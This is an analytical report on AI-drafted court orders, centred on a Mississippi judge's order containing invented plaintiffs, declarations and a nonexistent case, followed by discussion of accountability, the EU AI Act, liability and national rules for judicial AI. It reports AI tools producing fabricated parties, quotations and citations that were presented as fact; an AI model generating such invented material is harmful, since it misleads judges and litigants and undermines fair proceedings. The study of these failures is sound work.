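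### The order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

Mississippi passed House Bill 1193 in April 2025. The law stops public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or running diversity programs, and restricts discussion of a list of "divisive concepts" about subjects such as race, sex and religion. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, which suspended the law until he could hear the case more fully.

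Much of the order was made up. It named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part, according to the later appeal ruling as reported in PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Wingate. The order also quoted words that were not in the law and described the closure, at three colleges, of diversity programs that had apparently never existed. According to Vance and Bose's *AI ruling?* (2025), the supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association, which had no case before the court.

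The state's lawyers asked for a correction on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a new version that carried the old date, and took the original off the docket, the court's public list of filings. The new version still cited a 1974 decision by the federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose searched for the decision and reported on 28 July that either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong. The citation sounds plausible because Norfolk is in that court's territory and many school desegregation cases date from those years.

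The state then asked Wingate to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket. It expected an appeal, and States Newsroom quotes its argument that the parties were entitled to a complete record for the appeal court. Wingate refused on 1 August. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he relied on a rule that lets federal judges correct "clerical mistakes". Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction to block the law until the final judgment. The injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, including *Cousins*.

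Wingate explained the order only after Grassley (2025), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him nine questions on 6 October 2025 about how his chambers had prepared and checked it. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October through the director of the courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and that an early draft had then gone onto the docket without the usual reviews. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result.

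Wingate also said that a second clerk now had to review every draft, and that staff had to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing requirement would have exposed *Cousins*. He did not mention that case, although reporters had failed to find it three months earlier. Grassley had asked about both versions of the order, but Wingate did not say who or what had prepared the corrected one.

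The appeal went to the federal court for the Fifth Circuit. A few days before the hearing, the judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another district judge should take over the case, "especially in light of the use of AI", as MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, thirteen months after the press had raised the problem, it emerged that *Cousins* did not exist.

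On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different district judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts", according to Overley (2026). The court objected to the orders' legal reasoning as well as their invented material. In passages that the National Law Review (2026) reproduces, Smith wrote that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". Wingate had also said that the plaintiffs did not challenge the law's bans on unlawful discrimination, although several of the provisions they challenged arguably did nothing but ban it.

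Before reassigning the case, the court considered whether Wingate would find it hard to set aside his earlier views, whether sending the case back to him would reduce public respect for the courts, and whether assigning a new judge would waste too much effort. It thought that embarrassment might tempt him to prove he had been right. The third panel member, Catharina Haynes, concurred only in the opinion's last paragraph, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), so she agreed to vacate and reassign without endorsing Smith's account of Wingate's conduct.

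The ruling did not end the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. Their lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused a rehearing (*Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, 2026).

### Who answered to whom

In *Fitch*, no single forum held Wingate accountable in Bovens's full sense. The parties asked Wingate for an explanation and did not get one. Grassley got one but could not change the order. The appeal court changed the order and removed Wingate from the case, but it questioned the lawyers, and Wingate was not there to explain himself.

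The appeal court also depended on others, because Wingate had removed the original order from public view. A copy survived as an exhibit to a motion, and Smith thanked the state in the opinion for supplying one. The judges knew that AI was involved because Wingate had admitted it to Grassley. Without the senator's letter, they would have strongly suspected it from the very strange order but could not have been sure.

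Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose in July 2025 that probably nobody would ever find out what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it". She was right that the parties could not force an answer, but Senator Grassley later obtained one. He asked mainly about drafting and record-keeping, but a senator who dislikes a ruling could use the same sort of letter to pressure the judge who made it.

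The clerk answered to Wingate, who wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" without saying what it was. Judges normally hold their assistants accountable this way, largely out of public view. For a year the clerk was the only person known to have faced consequences. This looks somewhat like Elish's crumple zone, except that the appeal court later blamed the judge.

All nine of Grassley's questions went to Judge Wingate, and Perplexity did not have to answer to anyone in the exchange. That may be fair, since a company that sells a general search service can hardly answer for a court that dockets an unread draft. Grassley asked which tool and version the chambers had used, and Wingate named the tool but not the version. He also did not say what the clerk had typed. The clerk may have asked for a model order with sample names, or may have asked for a plain summary of the docket and received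 eleven invented plaintiffs. Wingate's letter alone does not show whether the fault lay in the request or in the program.

Lawyers who make the same mistake are held much more fully accountable. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a Dallas lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500 for a brief with invented citations. The court questioned her in writing, did not believe her answers and questioned her again. Legal Newsline's *AI hallucinations in Dallas lawyer’s brief lead to sanctions* reports that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Fifth Circuit's opinion (2026) cited a database that by then listed 239 cases of AI hallucinations in filings by American lawyers.

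Grassley pointed out that in another of Wingate's cases, a lawyer suspected of filing material invented by AI had to explain it under oath to a magistrate judge. Wingate gave his own explanation in a letter to an administrator.

Judicial independence explains some of this difference, but Wingate could have told the parties in August what he told a senator in October without threatening his independence. The state had asked how four people who were not in the case came to be quoted as evidence, a question about the record, not his view of the law.

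### Did the inventions change the result?

At the August hearing, one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). McDuff, for the plaintiffs, agreed that the errors were serious. But he told the court that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He argued that Wingate had decided before the AI draft existed, so the draft could not have influenced him.

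This is plausible, because judges often tell a clerk which side has won and have the clerk write the first draft. A dated note of the decision and its main grounds would be good evidence that it happened here, but Wingate mentions no such note in his letter. He also did not say whether he had read the draft before it went onto the docket.

Some of the inventions could hardly have mattered, since the law's effect on free speech does not depend on whether the Mississippi Library Association was a plaintiff. But if Wingate believed the invented closures were real, they may well have made the case look more urgent. To get a restraining order, plaintiffs have to show that they are likely to suffer harm that a court could not repair later, and news that colleges had already shut their programs would help to show this.

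Wingate reached the same result three days later without the invented facts. The result may never have depended on them. But the Fifth Circuit thought he might have been unable to give up his conclusion after losing the evidence for it, since he had deleted the false statements without explaining why the order should stand without them. Reasons written before anyone noticed the errors might have shown whether the decision had other good grounds, but the corrected order could not, because by then Wingate had a position to defend.

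In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the trial judge's statement that the score had not changed the sentence. Wingate likewise maintained that the errors had not affected his judgment, but the Fifth Circuit did not rely on his assurance. It could reassign the case because he would probably find it hard to start afresh and because an objective observer might doubt the fairness of the proceedings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes similar wording for the second reason. Reassignment takes time, but a court can order it without knowing how far a machine influenced the original judge.

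Another problem with McDuff's defence is that, if Wingate decided first and the clerk's program supplied the grounds afterwards, the published reasons were not his own. The parties would then have spent the summer arguing about a text that did not explain his decision. Human judges also look for grounds after deciding, but they can fail to find any. A program that invents four declarations removes that obstacle.

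The Fifth Circuit could not tell who was to blame for the bad legal reasoning either. Smith wrote sarcastically that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, but the uncertainty was real. Although a reader can recognise an invented case as the work of a machine, a careless reading of a statute looks the same whether it came from the judge, the clerk or the program.

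### Other judges and other forums

Wingate withdrew his order on the same day that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case. Neals's opinion contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Misstated outcomes are slightly harder to catch, because a search confirms that the case exists but only reading it shows which side won. Grassley also sent questions to Neals, and both judges blamed their staff's use of AI, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports.

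Both judges also said that the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. If so, the episodes show what happens without that review, but they can't be used to judge how well it works. Wingate's usual review already included a citation-checking tool that uses AI, and clerks verified the tool's work.

In Oklahoma, a state judge used ChatGPT himself rather than through a clerk. According to Dechert, he told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used it for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. He therefore had to answer questions from a law enforcement agency, whereas Wingate had received a letter from a senator.

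In the California appeal that Judge Campos described, the unchecked citations came from the parties. Judges often ask the winning side to submit a proposed order, so they can adopt AI-written text even if no court employee uses a chatbot. A rule that only governs which tools court staff may use would not prevent this.

In November 2026, a New York state lawmaker proposed a bill that would expose judges to sanctions, or to referral for possible impeachment, if they recklessly include AI-fabricated case law in their rulings, according to *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority* (Berg, 2026). Under that standard, a judge who made a reasonable effort to check but missed one citation would presumably be protected, while one who signed without checking would be harder to excuse.

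As Berg describes it, the bill concerns case law. Applied to Wingate's orders, it would cover *Cousins* but not the eleven plaintiffs, the four declarations or the invented words of the statute, which did more damage. A judge who can lose office over a false citation, but not over an argument that the draft ignored, will spend spare time checking citations, when that time might be better spent on the losing side's brief. Some judges might also become less willing to admit that they had used AI, and *Fitch* shows how much an appeal court can depend on that admission.

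### A draft with nothing to look up

Most of the errors in these orders came to light because someone could look them up. Mississippi's lawyers knew who their opponents were, so they noticed within two days that the order named the wrong parties. Still, the existing forums do not have an impressive record. The citation to *Cousins* remained after a correction, a preliminary injunction and a senator's inquiry, although anyone with access to a legal database could have searched for the case in a few minutes.

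Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told the ABA Journal that she was almost certain AI had caused the errors in both federal cases, because she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or a quotation. Such fabrications are evidence that a machine wrote the text, and they give the other side a reason to ask who checked it. Better software or an automatic citation check would remove the fabrications, but would also remove this evidence of AI use.

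An appeal court can reject bad legal reasoning without knowing where it came from, which is an important limit to the worry about machine-written reasons. If Wingate's clerk had used a program that got every party, quotation and case right, and Wingate had issued its draft unread, the state would still have appealed because it had lost. The Fifth Circuit would still have examined the law afresh, as American appeal courts do, and would probably have found the same faults in the reading of House Bill 1193 and the treatment of the defendants' arguments. This limit is easy to overlook because the invented plaintiffs attracted much more attention than the faulty reasoning.

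That protection depends on whether someone can pay for it. Mississippi's attorney general has lawyers who could read the order line by line and appeal it. A tenant who loses a dispute over a deposit may have no lawyer, and an appeal may cost more than the sum at stake. If the draft in the tenant's case left out a good argument, the error would probably stand.

Appeals also offer less protection where the law leaves the trial judge a choice. American appeal courts mostly accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether $5,000 was a gift or a loan. The judge hears both, has no firm view, and gives the clerk's notes to a language model. The draft quotes both neighbours accurately and finds the lender more believable because her account was more detailed. The judge signs it. An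 appeal court would see a sensible finding of the kind it leaves to the trial judge, even though the judge never made it.

It is hard to say what a forum should catch in such a case. Someone who judges opinions only by their quality, as Volokh proposes, would see nothing wrong if the finding was reasonable. But the neighbour who lost came to court to have a judge decide whom to believe, and the appeal court deferred because it assumed a judge had done so. No judge had, and neither the neighbour nor the appeal court could discover this from the judgment.

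The people involved in *Fitch* seem to have shared that assumption. Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the truth of the cases he cited. McDuff, who wanted to save the injunction, argued that the judge had decided first, not that a program may decide whether to suspend a state law as long as it decides well. He would not have needed that argument if the order had contained correct names and real citations, because nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the judge had decided.

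## Who else can be made to answer

Perplexity never had to account for its part in the Mississippi order. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require some companies that make software for courts to account for theirs. The Act places duties on providers, which develop systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, such as courts or ministries, which use them. Other ways to make someone besides the judge answer include independent audits, logs, public ownership and lawsuits against suppliers. But judges also need to know whether a risk score in the file is wrong, and few of these measures help with that.

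### Which court tools count as high-risk

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which *Annex III* lists by purpose. Point 8(a) covers AI meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. *Recital 61* (2024), in the Act's preamble, adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". It also keeps purely administrative work out of the high-risk category if that work does not affect justice in individual cases.

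The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show where the Commission would draw the line. The Commission reads point 8(a) broadly, so a tool that helps either to research a case or to apply the law to it is high-risk. These are some of its examples:

| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the case file | Yes | Helps to interpret and apply the law |
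| Suggests precedents by analysing the facts | Yes | Helps to interpret and apply the law |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | Only retrieves information |
| Transcribes hearings | No | Records without evaluating |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | No | Administrative |
| Removes names from judgments | No | Administrative |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Narrow or preparatory task |

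Contini and colleagues would sort these tools by whether a judge can check the output, while the Commission sorts them by purpose, which can give different results. The Commission leaves transcription out, although it accepts that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights. That seems reasonable for dictated minutes that everyone in the room can read, but not for a transcript whose recording the court has deleted.

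Two of the administrative examples have already led to disputes about who decides. The court in Rome found that Italy's ministry had taken a decision away from judges by removing every name from published judgments. The Rowicz case concerned a program that assigns cases to judges in Poland. Such software may well be harmless if it only balances workloads, but a minister who wanted to influence a trial could do more by choosing the judge than by improving a search engine.

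The Commission also leaves out programs that build a timeline from the evidence, reasoning that they organise material without evaluating it. But a person or a program has to choose which events to include. A judge who relies on a timeline that omits a phone call has no reason to look for the call.

Risk scores fall mainly under point 6(d) of the list, which covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, unless it relies on profiling alone. The Commission counts prison services and criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose, so the parts of RisCanvi that count as AI would be high-risk. Under Dribia's definition of AI, the Act would cover RisCanvi's logistic regression formula for general reoffending but not its weighted sum for violent reoffending. An inmate could then have more rights over the rating for general reoffending than over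 the rating for violent reoffending, though both appear on the same sheet.

General chatbots are harder to classify because a system's category depends on what its provider intended it for. According to the Commission, the circumstances in which a judge uses the system do not decide the matter. However, under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that gives a general system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. A court that adopted a chatbot for drafting judgments might then have to document a model it did not help build. The original supplier would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a sentence in the terms of use could be enough to do.

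Point 8(a) does not cover tools that lawyers use. The Act's rules for court tools therefore do not apply to AI that the winning side used to write a proposed order, even if the judge adopts the order.

### A start in December 2027

None of these duties applies to court tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. It amends Article 113 so that the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. In the preamble, lawmakers cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing compliance.

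The Act will generally apply to tools already in use by then only after a significant change in their design, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. RisCanvi, in use since 2009, could run for years more without new duties. If Catalonia follows Dribia's recommendation to replace the tool's formulas with machine learning, and does so after the rules start, the duties would probably apply at once.

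### What the provider and the deployer owe

A provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in automatic logging and write instructions for use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a guide to the Act, also lists an assessment before the system goes on the market, a CE mark, registration and a duty to correct faults.

Article 43 lets the providers of court tools carry out these assessments themselves, although Contini and colleagues assume that third parties will do so. A company selling a program that drafts judgments can therefore declare that its own program complies. The European Union's new list of specialities for outside assessors confirms their narrow role, since the only Annex III systems it includes are biometric ones, such as face recognition.

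The provider may also decide that its tool is exempt because the tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task. It must still register the tool, but the Omnibus deleted the requirement to include a short summary of its reasons, so anyone who doubts the exemption will know which one the provider claims but not why.

National authorities can investigate later. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive control over many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but not over those used in the administration of justice. The Act prohibits market inspectors from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so an inspector may examine a sentencing tool but not tell a judge what sentence to pass.

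The European Union's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes two further duties: to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to ensure that any input data the deployer controls is relevant and representative. Public authorities must also register their use of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Entries for court tools are public, but those for risk scores used in law enforcement go into a closed part of the database.

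Under Article 27, a public body must assess how a system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. It must describe who the system could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Omnibus lets the body refer to an existing data protection assessment and provides for a standard questionnaire. This will save work, but a court that completes one assessment by referring to another may not think carefully about either.

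A fundamental rights assessment might reveal that bail judges have ten minutes per case and no access to the questionnaire behind a score. A court could then change its timetable or decide not to buy the tool. An assessment at that stage would give judges more control than a warning printed on each report, but it still concerns cases in general rather than individual ones.

### What human oversight demands

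Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

In a courtroom, the overseer will usually be the judge. Article 14 gives the judge the power to disregard a score and some knowledge of when the tool performs badly, but no way to recognise which individual scores are wrong. Product design rules also cannot give the judge more time in a bail hearing.

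The AI Act's rule on automation bias has the same weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), finds that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of bias. A provider can warn in the manual that people accept too many high-risk ratings, but a prison can undo that warning by requiring written reasons for every change to a rating and none for accepting one.

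Training may help, and Contini and colleagues want judges to receive it. The Omnibus reworded the general duty to train staff in AI. Providers and deployers must support learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains. That duty could be awkward in a court, because a ministry that runs the software would have to make sure judges are competent to oversee it without assessing how they decide cases.

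### What the defendant may ask

Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

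Readers cannot tell from a judgment how far the judge relied on software. Requiring courts to say whether a score was decisive or a program wrote the first draft could solve part of this problem, but the explanation would still depend on the judge's own account.

An explanation under Article 86 would not necessarily reveal how the system reached its output. If Article 86 had applied to Eric Loomis, he could have asked what part COMPAS played in his sentence. But the judge had already told him that in court, and Loomis wanted to see COMPAS's formula.

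European data protection law may offer more where a machine takes the whole decision. In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person refused credit could learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A contribution published by AlgoSoc examines how much Article 86 adds to this law and concludes that it can still be useful. Article 86 clearly goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person takes with a machine's help.

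Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that EU or national law may restrict the right, so a government could exempt some uses in prisons or criminal investigations. The right also probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027, when the rules that make a court tool "high-risk" start, even though the Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86.

An explanation given after the decision can support an appeal but comes too late to prevent a mistake. It would be better for the parties to see the score, its inputs and any known error rates before the hearing, while the judge can still correct an error.

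### Taking somebody else's check on trust

Contini and colleagues think all this leaves the judge in much the same position as before. Outside checks measure how a system treats groups, while a judge sees one output about one defendant. Their example is the Act's ban on certain unjustified or disproportionate treatment of people because of their social behaviour. A judge cannot tell whether a particular suggestion results from such treatment and has to trust whoever tested the system.

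Their concern about the cost of such checks applies less to a tool that many courts share. A €200,000 audit that covers 10,000 decisions would cost €20 per decision. For a tool that one court uses 200 times a year, the same audit would cost €1,000 per decision.

The Act's oversight rules could also produce the empty procedure that Koulu warned about. Suppose a court's software makes the judge tick a box marked "reviewed" before each order. After a year, the court could have a record of 10,000 ticks even if the judge had read nothing. That record might make a complaint harder to win because it looks like evidence of care.

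The best reply is that judges already rely on instruments and experts they cannot check. A judge who convicts a drunk driver on a breath test does not know how the sensor works, but most people are satisfied because an inspector has certified the device.

A breath test result is easier to check than a risk score. The inspector can test the device on samples with a known amount of alcohol. If its readings are nearly always within 5 percent of the right answer, a driver's reading of 2.0 grams probably means between about 1.9 and 2.1, so the device's general accuracy is also useful evidence about the individual driver. The driver may also be able to get a blood test. A certificate for a risk tool can cover only its results across a group, and no second instrument can measure what the defendant will do next year.

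The reply is therefore stronger for some court tools than for others. A certificate based on thousands of hours of hearings could justify trusting a transcription program in ordinary conditions, provided the recording is kept so that doubtful passages can be checked. A certificate for a risk score can justify treating the score as a reasonable estimate about similar people, but it cannot establish whether a court should lock someone up on the basis of that estimate.

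### Audits, logs and ownership

Group checks can still expose mistakes that affect individuals. Dribia, for example, found that a RisCanvi cut-off in the running program differed from the one in the developers' report. Such a mistake could change many people's ratings, and staff could find those people by recalculating the scores, much as officials searched old files for the error in Form E. An independent auditor with access to the code is much more likely to find the fault than a judge who sees one result.

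An auditor should ideally be independent of both the supplier and the ministry that bought the tool, and have the right to publish its findings. The court should keep using the audited version until someone has tested the next one.

Logs are more useful in individual cases because they record what happened in each one. In *Fitch*, a log of the clerk's request might have shown whether the clerk or Perplexity was to blame for the invented plaintiffs. But the Act's six-month minimum is short for litigation. The Fifth Circuit held its hearing more than thirteen months after Wingate's order, so a court that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted it. Courts could avoid this by keeping logs until all appeals are over.

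Public ownership removes the excuse that a supplier's formula is a trade secret. It can also give the parties an institution to question, such as Italy's Court of Cassation, which has its own database. Under the AI Act, a court that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider too. The court could not blame a supplier for the design, but it would be assessing its own product.

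Which public body owns the tool matters as much as whether it is publicly owned. A ministry that owns court software can influence procedure, as the ministry in Rome did. If a supreme court owns it, the executive has less influence, but lower judges may treat the tool's suggestions as instructions from a higher court. Finland's drunk-driving guidelines avoid much of this because judges write them together and explain their aims. A court could put a risk tool under a similar committee and publish the tool's weights. Judges could then dispute the policy behind a score, but they still could not check the prediction.

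### Suing the supplier

A defendant cannot normally sue a judge for a mistaken decision, so they may consider suing the maker of the software instead. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier in principle. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases it can presume a defect or a causal link.

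The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover the loss of a month's liberty or of a lawsuit, nor discrimination or purely financial loss as such.

Suppose a faulty formula doubles a man's risk score and a judge keeps him in custody for an extra month. He loses €2,500 in wages and becomes depressed. The directive would not compensate him for wages lost just because he was in custody. He might have a claim for a medically diagnosed psychological illness and for income lost because of it, but he would have to show that the defect caused the illness. The supplier could argue that the judge would have detained him anyway, and the judge's written reasons might support that.

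The directive does not reduce a maker's liability just because someone else's conduct, such as the judge's, also contributed to the harm. That at least weakens the defence that the tool only "informed" a decision. But it is still hard to show that a tool's statistical errors make it defective if it makes no more mistakes than its maker said it would.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. National law on negligence and state liability still applies, so what a wrongly detained person can recover depends a good deal on the country.

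Courts and ministries can do more through contracts than injured people can do through lawsuits. Before they buy a tool, they can demand access to the weights, notice of every update, help with appeals and payment for rechecking old cases after a fault. A supplier who had signed such a contract would have a reason to look for errors. Access to the weights and prompt notice of faults might also help the judge spot a wrong score at the hearing, which money paid afterwards does not do.

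### Rules that name the judge

International texts on AI in courts mostly set principles and leave the details to governments and courts. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter says users should remain in control and be free to depart from a tool's result. The Council's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is more specific and requires states that join to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially influenced. UNESCO's guidelines for courts call for auditable tools and human oversight, but they are not binding.

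National rules tend to repeat that the judge is responsible. What they add to that varies a good deal.

The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It treats summarising a text as a suitable use of AI, since the judge can read the original, and advises against relying on AI to find law that the judge cannot verify independently. This resembles Contini and colleagues' test. But the guidance helps the losing party much less than it helps judges, because judges generally do not have to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment.

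The US federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. They warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI, told users to verify everything it produces and held them accountable for the work. They left users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and encouraged individual courts to write their own policies. The guidance mostly leaves each court to decide how to check AI output. One such method is the new rule in Wingate's own chambers that staff must print every cited case.

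Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves decisions to judges and provides for training. The Ministry of Justice authorises AI systems for the courts until the AI Act is fully in effect, so the EU's delay of the Act probably prolongs the ministry's role. Authorisation may keep bad tools out, but it does not help judges spot errors made by an authorised tool. The authorisation role also gives more power to a ministry that has already lost one case for taking over a judge's decision.

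China's Supreme People's Court says in its December 2022 opinion that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, however far the technology advances. The judge remains responsible for the judgment. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time, which gives them real control, at least on paper. But the same opinion encourages systems that warn when a judgment deviates from similar cases. A judge may hesitate to ignore a suggestion if the system will warn a superior about the result.

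In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling on whether an autistic child's family had to pay towards his medical care. A judge in Cartagena had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached his decision on other grounds before he consulted the program. It still said that judges must be open about such use, verify the answers and never let the program replace their own reasoning. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to write guidelines. Because the judge had disclosed the questions and answers, the Constitutional Court could compare them with his reasons. McDuff made a similar argument for Wingate, but in that case the parties had never seen the exchange with the program.

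Brazil's rules give courts more means of oversight. Resolution 615 of 2025, from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, keeps the judge fully responsible but also sets up a national committee, sorts tools by risk and provides for audits and monitoring. If a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision, the judge need not say so in the text, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. An auditor could therefore identify the cases a faulty program had affected, though a party to one of those cases might never know to ask whether AI was used.

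The resolution also forbids courts from basing decisions on AI that evaluates people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. Brazilian judges therefore do not have to work out whether such a score is right. They may still have to predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, and the ban does not make those predictions more accurate.
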